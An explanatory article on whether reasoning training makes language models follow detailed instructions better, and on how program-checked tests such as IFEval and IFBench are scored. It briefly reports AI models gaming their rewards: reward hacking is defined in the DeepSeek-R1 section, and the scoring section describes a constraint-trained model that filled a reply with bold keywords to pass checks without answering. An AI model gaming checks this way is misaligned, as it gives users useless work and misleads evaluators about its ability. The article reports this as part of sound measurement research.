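# Whether reasoning training makes language models follow detailed instructions better, and how instruction following is measured

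## What detailed instructions ask of a model, and what reasoning training is

Instruction following is a language model's ability to meet the particular conditions in a user's request as well as address its general topic. Developers measure it separately from knowledge or problem solving because a response can be accurate and still have the wrong length, layout or tone. Since about 2024, developers have also trained models heavily on mathematics, code and other problems whose answers a program can check. This reasoning training produces models that write out long working before they answer. Whether it also makes models better at following detailed instructions is disputed, partly because "reasoning" can refer to a kind of training or to something a model does when it answers.

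Take an ordinary request. A building manager asks a model for a notice telling residents that the water will be off on Thursday from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. The manager wants 50 to 70 words, the phrase "fill a jug the night before", exactly three bullet points, language that suits people who are still learning English, and no use of the word "leak". The model produces this:

> - Building management will turn off the water to all apartments on Thursday from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. for essential maintenance.
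> - Fill a jug the night before, and don't use washing machines or dishwashers while the water is off.
> - When the water is back on, run the cold tap for two minutes, because sediment may discolour the water at first. If you have questions, contact the building office.

The notice gives the right times and useful advice. It includes the required phrase and the three bullet points, and it doesn't use the word "leak". But it is 77 words long, seven over the limit, and someone in their first year of learning English will struggle to understand "residual sediment" or "refrain from operating".

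A constraint is a condition that a request places on the response. This request has five, and the notice breaks two of them. The task is to write the notice. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between task and constraints in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, and note that the two can conflict, as in a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear more than once.

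Four of the manager's constraints are verifiable, meaning that a short program can check them by counting the words, searching for the phrase, counting the bullets and searching for "leak". The request about language learners is a semantic instruction, which is open-ended and needs a person or another model to judge it. A readability formula would give a rough proxy, but a text of short words and sentences can still confuse a beginner.

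A small change in wording can determine whether a program can check a constraint or a reader has to. A text search can check the instruction "Leave out the word 'leak'," but the similar instruction "Don't tell them why the water is off" needs a reader. A notice about a burst pipe would pass the text search and still give the reason the manager wanted left out.

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) sorts 15 constraints into four families: length, lexical (a required keyword or language), format, and affix (how a response begins or ends). The researchers left out audience because they kept only constraints that a Python program could verify. Pyatkin and colleagues make a similar choice and acknowledge that software cannot easily check everything users ask for. The scoring rule determines whether a response that meets most of its checkable constraints earns most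 of the marks or none.

### From base model to released model

A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The Allen Institute for AI published the data and intermediate models for every stage of its Olmo 3 family, so it is a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion more in a "midtraining" phase that leans towards mathematics, code and reasoning, then a shorter phase on long documents. This produces a base model, which continues text and may not carry out a request. Given the manager's request, it might write a notice, or it might write four more requests in the same style. The developers deliberately put instructions and written-out reasoning into the midtraining data, so the base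 model has already been trained on some of both.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to reproduce good responses to a set of requests. The set for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model has about 2.27 million examples, of which roughly 359,000 contain requests with precise constraints. For those, the developers had another model write the responses, checked each one with a program, and kept only those that passed. The model is therefore trained on constraints before reinforcement learning begins.

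The next stage trains the model on preferences. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) credit models like InstructGPT with establishing this recipe of fine-tuning followed by preference training. Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs themselves and needs no reward model. Human involvement has also declined. For the Olmo 3 reasoning models, the preferred response in each pair comes from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion, so no person chooses between them.

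Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that Lambert and colleagues introduced, comes last. It replaces the reward model with a program that checks responses. In Tülu 3, a response earns a reward of 10 if it passes the check and 0 otherwise. RLVR covered more than mathematics from the start. The original set held 14,973 mathematics problems and the same number of requests with verifiable constraints. Olmo 3 uses 30,186 prompts of each kind, plus code and general chat. Its checker for constraints gives 1 if the response meets all of them and 0 otherwise. Chat has no such checker, so an LLM judge (a language model that decides how well a response meets a criterion) gives a score between 0 and 1.

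Developers vary the order of these stages. Apertus 1.5, one of several open models that *Represented but misread* (2026) follows through training, goes from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning and then to preference training. One branch of Olmo 3, RL-Zero, skips fine-tuning and preference training and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The stages after the base model also take much less time than training the base model itself. They took about nine of the 56 days spent training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model.

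### One step of RLVR

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now the usual algorithm for RLVR. Tülu 3 used an older algorithm, PPO, which needs a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses less compute because it replaces that estimate with the rewards for the model's other answers to the same question.

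Suppose the training question asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The model writes eight answers, with some randomness so that they differ. A program extracts the final number from each and compares it with 210. Two answers match and earn 1, and six do not and earn 0, so the average reward is 0.25. GRPO then gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

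The standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in the two right answers become somewhat more probable and the tokens in the six wrong ones somewhat less. A clipping rule limits how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability, and many versions add a penalty for differing from an earlier copy of the model. The process then repeats with the next batch of questions.

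The size of the push depends on how often the model succeeds:

| Right answers out of 8 | Average reward | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none |

A right answer is reinforced strongly when the model rarely gets the question right. The model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong or always gets right. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to fix this for questions the model always gets wrong, while Ettinger and colleagues drop both kinds. They also don't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so inflates the weight of questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. In their version, the two right answers above would get +0.75 and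 the six wrong ones −0.25.

Real runs repeat this step thousands of times. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, using 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step. They avoided learned reward models in this training because of reward hacking, in which a model raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

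The same step works on the water notice, with a checker for the four verifiable constraints in place of the number 210. Under an all-or-nothing rule like Olmo 3's, the 77-word notice scores 0. If seven words were cut from its last sentence, it would get full marks, even though it would still contain "residual sediment". The reward doesn't reflect whether residents who are learning English can understand the notice unless someone adds a judge to assess that.

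### Reasoning traces, distillation and thinking modes

The R1-Zero prompt required the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and the format was right, not on the content of the reasoning. During training, the responses grew steadily longer, and accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

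The text between the first pair of markers is the reasoning trace. Interfaces and tests usually separate it from the answer, and Ettinger and colleagues remove it before scoring. The manager's 70-word limit therefore applies only to the notice, even if the trace contains thousands of words of drafting and counting.

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand examples of more readable reasoning and then ran reinforcement learning. It next fine-tuned the model on about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). The last stage was more reinforcement learning, this time rewarding general helpfulness as well as correct answers.

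Smaller models are often trained by distillation, a shortcut in which a strong model writes out traces and answers and the smaller model learns to reproduce them through supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek did this with 800,000 samples from R1, which it used to train Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues distinguish two routes to a reasoning model. One is training on long traces, with or without reinforcement learning afterwards, and the other is reinforcement learning straight from a base model. The choice of route could affect instruction following, because a distilled model learns its teacher's other behavior as well as its mathematics. A quarter of the R1 samples came from outside the reasoning set, and these included writing and role-play.

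Many recent models can answer with or without a trace. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that, after reasoning training, the Qwen team taught the model to do both by fine-tuning it on a mixture of responses with and without traces. Users can switch between the two with a short flag in the prompt, and developers can do so with a setting. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that turning thinking off places an empty trace at the start of the response, which the model has learned to follow with a direct answer. Qwen3 also allows a limit on the length of the trace. When the trace reaches that limit, the system cuts it short and inserts a sentence telling the model to give its solution now.

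"Thinking off" can mean different things. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) inserts an empty trace into Olmo 3 Think, which makes the model skip the reasoning it was trained to do before answering. Qwen3, by contrast, has been trained to answer directly. *Represented but misread* concerns text models, but *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test on images and video, compared the official off setting with a thinking prompt whose trace was empty. Models including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate with the empty trace.

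### Three questions that need three comparisons

To test whether training on mathematics and code carries over to following instructions, a researcher would train one model on mathematics or code alone and compare how it handles requests like the water notice before and after. Constraint examples in the training data would spoil the comparison. The RL-Zero branch of Olmo 3 comes close to this design, because its developers ran reinforcement learning separately on mathematics, on code and on precise instructions, each time from the same base model.

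Whether thinking before answering helps a given model is a separate question from whether reasoning training helped it, because the weights stay fixed and only thinking is turned on or off. A model might do better on the notice with thinking on, because it can draft, count the words and trim, even if its mathematics training had not improved its instruction following or had made it worse.

Models can also be trained directly on constraints, with the reward coming from the word count and the phrase search. Improvement on the practised constraints would be unsurprising. It is harder to establish whether the model has learned to follow constraints it hasn't practised, so Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 new constraints for training and a separate 58 for testing.

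Released models tend to combine all of this. Qwen3 went through reasoning training on 3,995 problems with checkers, then fine-tuning that included instruction-following data, and then more reinforcement learning that explicitly rewarded instruction following. Comparing sibling models does not necessarily isolate the effect of reasoning training either. Olmo 3 Instruct answers without a reasoning trace, but its fine-tuning started from Olmo 3 Think's fine-tuned weights, so it has also had reasoning training and is not a clean control. A gap in scores between a "reasoning model" and a "chat model" could come from any of these differences, and some researchers who seem to disagree about reasoning have measured the effects of different ones.

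## Three views on whether reasoning training helps

Researchers hold three main views on whether reasoning training helps models follow instructions. Some argue that it makes models worse at following them (the trade-off view). Others argue that reasoning helps, because a request with many conditions takes planning (the planning view). A third group holds that instruction following is a narrow skill that improves mainly when developers train for it (the narrow-skill view). Only some of these researchers have tested reasoning training itself.

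### The trade-off view

Fu and colleagues describe an "intelligence-obedience trade-off," in which models get worse at doing what users ask as they get better at solving problems. Their argument has three premises.

1. The reward in reasoning training depends on the final answer being correct, so a model loses nothing by breaking a word limit or ignoring a requested format.
2. This training makes reasoning traces longer.
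3. A longer trace puts more text between the user's constraints and the answer, which weakens the constraints' influence.

When the reward checks only whether an answer is correct, GRPO can reinforce responses that break other instructions. Suppose the training question about the whole numbers from 1 to 20 also asked for a reply of under 30 words, and two of the eight answers reached 210, one in 20 words and the other in 200. Both would get an advantage of +1.73, so training would reinforce both. Fu and colleagues don't spell this out, but their reward worked this way. It gave credit for a correct answer and, in one variant, added 0.1 for using the markers around the reasoning. Pyatkin and colleagues had the reverse problem when they rewarded models only for meeting constraints. An LLM judge rated the responses lower as answers to the underlying task.

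A reward that ignores constraints doesn't by itself reduce compliance, since a model could still follow them as often as before. The decline has to come from the longer traces, and Fu and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation that these put more distance between the constraints and the answer. To test this, they repeated the constraints at the end of the trace. Three models then met more of the constraints but solved fewer problems. That fits the explanation, though a reminder might help even if distance did no harm.

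Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, looked for a similar effect inside the models. When a language model produces a token, it gives different weights, called attention, to the tokens that came before. The researchers had GPT-4o pick out the words in each request that stated a constraint, then compared how much attention each model gave those words while writing its answer, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The words received less attention after reasoning, and the researchers suggest that this partly explains why most of their models broke more constraints when told to reason first. But attention weights add up to one at every step, so a long reasoning trace tends to leave less for the request whether or not the model breaks a constraint. The drop is therefore good evidence of a cause only if larger drops go with more violations.

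The same researchers also read cases where reasoning had changed the outcome, taken from IFEval, a widely used test of verifiable constraints, and ComplexBench, which combines constraints in more complicated ways. Reasoning helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON, and with odd wording rules, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model planned the content and neglected a simple limit, or when it added something well-meant that the user hadn't requested, like the line in the water notice about contacting the building office. Distance alone can't explain this pattern, because a rule about the letter q is just as far from the answer as a word limit.

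Most of this evidence concerns thinking before answering, not training. Li and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3 with the reasoning model R1, which scored 1.9 points lower on IFEval and 0.1 lower on ComplexBench, but they acknowledge that such comparisons aren't fully controlled. The main support for the claim about training therefore comes from Fu and colleagues, who trained models themselves.

If the trade-off view is right, compliance should fall as reasoning training continues and as reasoning traces get longer, and adding constraints to a problem should make a model less likely to solve it. Fu and colleagues report all three patterns on MathIF, their test of math problems with added constraints. They also suggest that the trade-off is inherent. A well-controlled case in which reasoning training caused no loss of compliance would be strong evidence against this claim.

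### The planning view

Suppose the building manager had written, "Use one bullet point for each hour the water is off. If that's more than three, put the times in the first line." The water is off from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m., so the notice needs four bullet points, and because four is more than three, the times go in the first line. The manager never mentions the number four, and a model that doesn't work it out can write a tidy notice that breaks both constraints.

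In *ImpRIF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), from ByteDance and Beihang University, base their argument on requests like this. They represent each constraint as a graph whose nodes are calculations, facts to recall and conditions to check. The links show which steps depend on which. They argue that a model can follow instructions reliably only if it understands this hidden structure.

In *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025), Qin, Li and colleagues at Tencent make a similar argument about requests whose parts may apply together, in sequence or only in certain cases. The model has to work out which parts to carry out and how to follow all the rules that apply.

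A reasoning trace gives a model room to list requirements, draft and count before it answers. It has to do this first because it writes its answer one token at a time and can't go back to correct it. *Light-IF* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the user wants a ten-sentence article about the sounds of a city at night, and the third word of the fourth sentence must be "light" or "lights". In its trace, Qwen3-32B restated the requirements, wrote that it must check them, and began the article without checking anything. The researchers' own model drafted "under the neon lights" for the fourth sentence and numbered the words, which showed that "lights" came fourth. It then changed the opening to "Under neon lights" to make the word third.

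Supporters of this view concede that ordinary reasoning often fails. When Qin and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason step by step, its average over seven tests fell from 72.58 to 68.28. They blame "superficial" reasoning that only paraphrases the request, and Wang and colleagues call much the same thing "lazy reasoning". Qin and colleagues say this happens because a model has to work through a mathematics problem to reach the answer but can respond to a request straight away, as its earlier training taught it to do.

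Training a model to reason in sensible steps may not be enough to make it follow instructions much better. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on traces that restated the problem, analyzed the constraints, made a plan and verified the result. It scored 47.47 on a difficult test of multi-turn conversations, compared with 46.43 for a version trained without explicit reasoning and 54.11 for one trained on traces that followed the graph.

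This concession could make the planning view impossible to refute if "deep" reasoning simply meant reasoning that worked, so it matters how each group identifies a good trace. Yang and colleagues have a judge model compare the trace with a reference graph, so they can assess the reasoning separately from the answer. Qin and colleagues generate responses to each training request with and without reasoning, and skip the request only if the best response with reasoning scores lower than the worst one without it. They say this guarantees a causal link between the traces they keep and better compliance, but the rule is lenient.

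Wang and colleagues report that longer responses were associated with better compliance during training, the opposite of what the trade-off view predicts. But their reward included a bonus for length once a response met enough of its constraints, so the training itself created some of that association.

The planning view mostly supports teaching models to reason about requests. Yang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both train models to reason about instructions. Qin and colleagues add mathematics problems and call mathematical reasoning "crucial", but their evidence is modest. Training on mathematics alone raised the average score when the model reasoned before answering from 68.28 to 72.12, which is about the same as the model's score before training when it answered directly.

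If reasoning helps through planning, it should help most with the most intricate requests. Results for the fully trained model from Qin and colleagues fit this prediction only in part. On ComplexBench, it beat the original model by 0.7 points where constraints simply applied together and by 5.2 points where they formed a chain, but by less than half a point where requests combined chains with branches. The original model answered without a reasoning trace, so these gains combine the effects of training on instructions and of using a trace.

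### The narrow-skill view

The plainest statement of this view is Declan Jackson's, reported in a post by Ai2 (2026), the Allen Institute for AI, about its test IFBench. Jackson works at Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models and counts IFBench towards its overall index. He argues that developers invest heavily in coding and tool use because gains there tend to carry over to other tasks. He considers instruction following narrower and says, in Ai2's paraphrase, that it "rarely improves as a byproduct of progress in those areas".

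Jackson gives two reasons why IFBench still separates the leading models, when most tests in the index stop doing so within about six months. The first is that following complex instructions overlaps little with the abilities most developers are training for. The second is that the test covers so many constraints and kinds of prompt that a focused training recipe can't raise the score quickly. Jackson also notes that IFBench scores cluster by model family and that the ranking doesn't match the overall index. That would be surprising if general ability drove the scores, but a ranking can't show which part of each developer's training made the difference.

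Jackson makes this claim about coding and tool use and doesn't mention mathematics. "Rarely" allows for exceptions, and Jackson doesn't say that reasoning training does any harm.

Pyatkin and colleagues, who built IFBench, support the view in a different way. Models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on IFEval's 25 constraints but scored below 50% on IFBench's new ones. The researchers conclude that most models have overfitted, learning the familiar constraints without acquiring a general skill. Some of the gap may simply be due to difficulty, since the team deliberately included hard constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They recommend training on a larger and more varied set of constraints.

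They did not test whether training on mathematics improves instruction following. One of their results even fits the planning view. When both were trained on constraints, base models that reasoned before answering did better on IFBench than models that had already been through fine-tuning and preference training. Llama 3.1, for example, scored 54.1, compared with 44.6 for a Tülu 3 model built on it. But the two runs also differed in starting point and response length limit, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

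If instruction following is a narrow skill, progress in coding should barely change a model's IFBench scores, while training on constraints should raise them. The gains should also shrink as the test constraints become less like the ones it trained on.

### Where the views part

| Point in dispute | Trade-off view | Planning view | Narrow-skill view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on mathematics and code | Lowers compliance | Can help, alongside training on instructions | Rarely helps |
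| Thinking before answering | Usually hurts, especially with long traces | Helps if the trace plans and checks | No general claim |
| Training directly on instructions | Future training should take account of instructions | Teaches a way of reasoning that carries over to new requests | Necessary, and carries over better when the constraints are varied |
| What scores mean | General tests can miss the cost on hard problems | Tests of simple, explicit constraints miss hidden structure | A high IFEval score may reflect practice on its constraints |

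Two similar experiments gave different results on whether training in mathematics affects instruction following. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, applied reinforcement learning on mathematics to Qwen3-14B-Base, and its IFEval score rose only from 69.2 to 70.0. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used the same model and problems from the first study's collection, but the score fell from 66.2 to 59.6. A Gemma model lost only about one point. Distillation had a much worse effect in both studies, cutting Qwen's score to about 42 in the first and 22 in the second. The training method may therefore matter more than the subject.

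Cheng and colleagues also offer a theory in which training on mathematics can either help or hurt. They treat a model as picking a strategy and then carrying it out. Reinforcement learning favors the strategies that worked on the training problems, and the model carries that preference over to new requests that resemble them. In the limiting case that they analyze:

chance of picking a strategy that works = P(favored and works) ÷ P(favored)

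Here P stands for the original model's probabilities on the new request. As an invented example, suppose that, for the water notice, a model starts writing at once 50% of the time, drafts and counts 30% of the time, and writes a long explanation 20% of the time. Only drafting and counting meets every constraint. If training on mathematics favors both drafting and long explanations, the chance of success doubles from 0.3 to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. If it favors only long explanations, the chance falls to zero. Cheng and colleagues examined strategies on mathematics, science and coding questions, not on requests like the notice. If the theory holds for such requests, the same kind of training could help one model and harm another.

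The trade-off and planning views also overlap on thinking before answering. Li and colleagues and Qin and colleagues agree that ordinary step-by-step prompting usually lowers compliance. They disagree about whether this happens because the trace takes attention away from the constraints or because the reasoning in it is shallow. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a trace that checks the constraints also repeats them close to the answer. Fu and colleagues' experiment with repeating the constraints fits both. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the length of the trace and the amount of checking independently.

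The narrow-skill view is compatible with much of the other two views. A skill that rarely improves as a byproduct of other training could also get worse, as the trade-off view holds. Planning could also be the best way to handle a complicated request, even if models learn to plan for such requests only by practising on them. Supporters of the planning and narrow-skill views both expect direct training to work, but they disagree about how much of the benefit comes from reasoning and how much from the variety of the constraints.

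The three views conflict mainly in their strongest claims. If mathematical reasoning is crucial to following instructions, as Qin and colleagues maintain, then progress in mathematics should regularly improve instruction following, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the skill is narrow. If the trade-off between reasoning and instruction following is inherent, no training should improve both, but Yang and colleagues report that their training on instructions raised scores on instruction-following tests and on two mathematics tests.

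## How tests checked by a program are built and scored

IFEval, which researchers at Google and Yale released in November 2023, is the most widely used test of verifiable constraints, and later tests such as IFBench score responses in much the same way. Before IFEval, developers could pay people to grade responses, which was slow and hard to reproduce, or use an LLM judge, which might be biased or not capable enough. IFEval avoids both problems by testing only conditions that a short program can check (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023, *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*).

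IFEval has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint. Some types set a number of words, sentences, paragraphs or bullet points. Others require or forbid certain words, ask for a reply in Korean or in JSON (a data format), ban commas, or fix the closing phrase. Each type has its own checking function, and each prompt comes with the settings the function needs. If a prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words, the settings are "at least" and 400. An example in the UK AI Security Institute's *IFEval* documentation bans commas, requires at least three highlighted sections and sets a word count, so three functions check the response.

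Zhou and colleagues wrote each prompt by attaching one to three randomly chosen constraints to a simple task, such as writing an essay. Random choice can produce contradictions, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, so they used a language model to find illogical prompts and removed them. They then had a model rephrase the rest, because a model that does well on a single phrasing may have learned only that phrasing. Finally, they checked and edited the prompts by hand.

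### What a checker does and where it goes wrong

Suppose a prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake". A simple checker takes three lines:

```
check_ending(response, phrase):
    text = trim spaces and line breaks from response
    return PASS if text ends with phrase, otherwise FAIL
```

A checker can produce a false negative, meaning that it rejects a response that follows the instruction. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that is told to end an email with `P.S. I do like the cake` and writes `P.S. **I do like the cake**`. The asterisks are Markdown formatting, which most chat windows would show as bold text, so a reader would say the model had followed the instruction. The checker returns FAIL because it compares characters, and the required phrase has no asterisks.

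Programs that check mathematics answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of checker errors in RLVR, reports that when rule-based checkers accept a mathematics answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but that on average they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. Differences in formatting and notation cause many of the wrong rejections. Each one slightly lowers the score in a test, while in training it means that a correct response gets no reward.

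Other mistakes come from the prompts and their settings. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) corrects faults of this kind in IFEval. One prompt asks for a tweet with at least four hashtags, but the function that counts characters could handle only the letters a to z, not "#". Five prompts contradict their settings. For example, one asks for the letter "o" at least six times, but the checker requires fewer than six. Another six prompts are impossible to satisfy, including one that tells the model to repeat a sentence containing a comma and to use no commas. Those 11 prompts make up 2% of the test, so even a model that followed instructions perfectly would reach only about 98% under strict scoring.

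A response can also pass every check and be useless. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. IFEval checks only the word limit, so a reply naming the wrong person would pass. Pyatkin and colleagues report a more extreme case from a model they had trained on constraints. The prompt asked what discount would maximize a flower shop's profit and required several keywords, at least 972 words and at least six highlighted passages. The model responded by repeating the keywords in bold many times, with no other text.

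### Four scores from the same responses

IFEval produces four scores. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which the response meets every constraint. Constraint-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints met, counted across all the prompts. Each has a strict version, which checks the response exactly as the model wrote it, and a loose version, which is meant to prevent false negatives, where a response that meets a constraint is marked as failing it.

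Loose scoring allows three edits:

- deleting the asterisks that mark bold or italic text
- deleting the first line, in case it is an introduction such as "Sure, here it is:"
- deleting the last line, in case it is a sign-off such as "Hope it helps."

Applying none, some or all of these edits gives eight versions of the response. A constraint counts as met if any of the eight passes.

Here are three invented prompts with one response to each:

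| Prompt and constraints | Response | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water notice: 50 to 70 words; "fill a jug the night before"; three bullet points; no "leak" | Opens with the line "Here is the notice you asked for:", followed by a 66-word notice that meets all four | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Poem: all lowercase; no commas | Meets both | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Thank-you email: the word "birthday"; no commas; ends "P.S. I do like the cake" | Includes "birthday", has a comma in the middle, and puts the last sentence in bold | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

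The introduction takes the first response to 73 words, so it breaks the limit until loose scoring deletes that line. Loose scoring also rescues the bold ending of the email, but no edit removes the comma. The four scores are:

| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level | 1 of 3 = 33.3% | 2 of 3 = 66.7% |
| Constraint-level | 6 of 9 = 66.7% | 8 of 9 = 88.9% |

The same three responses score anywhere from 33% to 89%, depending on the scoring method. The gaps in real results are smaller but still large enough to mislead. In the original IFEval results, GPT-4 scored 76.9% at the prompt level with strict scoring and 85.4% at the constraint level with loose scoring. Google's PaLM 2 Small scored 43.1% and 59.1% on the same two measures.

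Not everyone reports the same score. According to Dong and colleagues, the developers of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 use strict prompt-level accuracy. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four scores and calls this the standard protocol, which would give GPT-4 about 81.3%. Two papers can therefore report different results for the same model only because they scored it differently.

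Loose scoring can also be too lenient. Zhou and colleagues warn that a response that breaks a word limit may pass once its first line is deleted, and they treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one. The scoring code from Google Research (2024) makes the problem worse by trying the eight versions separately for each constraint. Suppose the water notice has 80 words, including 15 in its last bullet point. It passes the word limit because deleting the last line leaves 65 words, and it passes the bullet point check because the version with that line has three bullet points. The notice gets full marks, although no single version meets both constraints. Similarly, a response can pass the impossible prompt about commas if it puts the repeated sentence on its own line. A comment in the code accurately describes the loose score as an upper bound.

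### Why prompt-level accuracy falls as constraints are added

Suppose a model meets any one constraint with probability p, and meeting one constraint makes it neither more nor less likely to meet the others. The chance of meeting two is then p × p, and the chance of meeting three is p × p × p. For k constraints:

P(all k met) = p^k

Constraint-level accuracy stays at p however many constraints there are. Prompt-level accuracy falls quickly, and it also magnifies small differences in p:

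| Constraints in the prompt | All met if p = 0.90 | All met if p = 0.88 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 88.0% | 2.0 points |
| 3 | 72.9% | 68.1% | 4.8 points |
| 10 | 34.9% | 27.9% | 7.0 points |

If reasoning training lowered p from 0.90 to 0.88, one researcher could correctly report a loss of two points and another a loss of seven.

In practice p depends on the constraint. Dong and colleagues found that six strong models had average pass rates of about 99% for adding a title and 74% for using a letter a set number of times. If the two constraints are independent, their pass rates multiply, so responses to a prompt with both would pass about 73% of the time.

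Constraints may also not be independent. A water notice with an unwanted fourth bullet point may break the word limit because of it. For two constraints that a model meets equally often, the chance of meeting both is

P(both met) = p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

where φ (phi) is the correlation between passing one and passing the other. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the model always passes or fails them together. With p = 0.9, the chance of meeting both is 81% when φ is 0, 85.5% when φ is 0.5, and 90% when φ is 1. Positive correlation raises prompt-level accuracy and leaves constraint-level accuracy alone, because the same number of failures falls on fewer prompts.

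Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured the correlations between constraints. She gave 15 models prompts with 1 to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types, and checked each constraint with a program. The average correlation between two constraints was only 0.067. The few large correlations, of about 0.5, were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the response, such as the number of sentences.

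Adding constraints also made each one harder to meet. Vasileva found that the average pass rate for a single constraint started at about 72% and fell by roughly 8% of its value with each added constraint. At eight constraints it was 40.7%, and models met all eight 5.7% of the time. Once there were seven constraints, even GPT-5.5, the strongest model, met them all less than half the time. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three constraints or fewer. Many of her constraints are harder than IFEval's, so these thresholds don't apply to ordinary requests.

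The 5.7% is much higher than the formula predicts, since 0.407 to the power 8 is less than 0.1%. Much of the gap probably comes from pooling strong and weak models. If half the models met every constraint and the other half met each one 80% of the time, the average pass rate would be 90%, but the models would fully meet about 55% of ten-constraint prompts, rather than the 35% the formula predicts. Raising an average pass rate to a power therefore doesn't reliably predict how a group of models will do, even if each model's failures are nearly independent.

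The choice of score can also change how models rank. Gemini 3.1 Pro came third of the 15 models at the prompt level and eleventh at the constraint level. Vasileva attributes such differences to how correlated each model's failures are. Weighting could also contribute, because a prompt with 12 constraints counts 12 times in the overall constraint-level score and once in the prompt-level score.

A program that scores a reasoning model must also separate the answer from the working. Vasileva told models to put the answer between two markers, and her program scored the whole output if the markers were missing. Twelve models used the markers at least 90% of the time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro used them only 47% of the time, Kimi K2.6 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 73%. She treats missing markers as a sign that the scored text includes reasoning. A few hundred words of drafting would put the output over the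 manager's 70-word limit even if the notice itself had 65 words. Leaving out the markers also breaks an instruction, but a different one from the word limit.

### How much of a difference could be chance

A test uses a limited number of prompts, and another set of the same kind would give a slightly different score. If a model's accuracy is P and the test has n prompts, the standard error is

√(P × (1 − P) ÷ n)

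and about 1.96 times that gives a 95% margin. For the 541 prompts of IFEval and the 300 of IFBench, the margins in percentage points are:

| Prompt-level accuracy | 300 prompts | 541 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±5.7 | ±4.2 |
| 75% | ±4.9 | ±3.6 |
| 90% | ±3.4 | ±2.5 |
| 95% | ±2.5 | ±1.8 |

The formula applies directly only to prompt-level scores. Constraints in the same prompt share a response, so treating each one as a separate trial can understate the margin.

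These margins matter when interpreting some results on reasoning training. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the same Qwen base model's IFEval score rose by 0.8 points in a study by Huan and colleagues and fell by 6.6 points in one by Cheng and colleagues. If these are prompt-level scores, the net changes are about 4 and 36 prompts. The margin on a difference between two scores at that level is about ±5.7 points if the scores come from separate sets of prompts. It is usually smaller when both models answer the same prompts, because they tend to fail on the same ones. The rise is therefore indistinguishable from no change, while the fall is probably too large to result from the choice of prompts. Neither calculation accounts for random variation in training, and measuring that would require repeated training runs.

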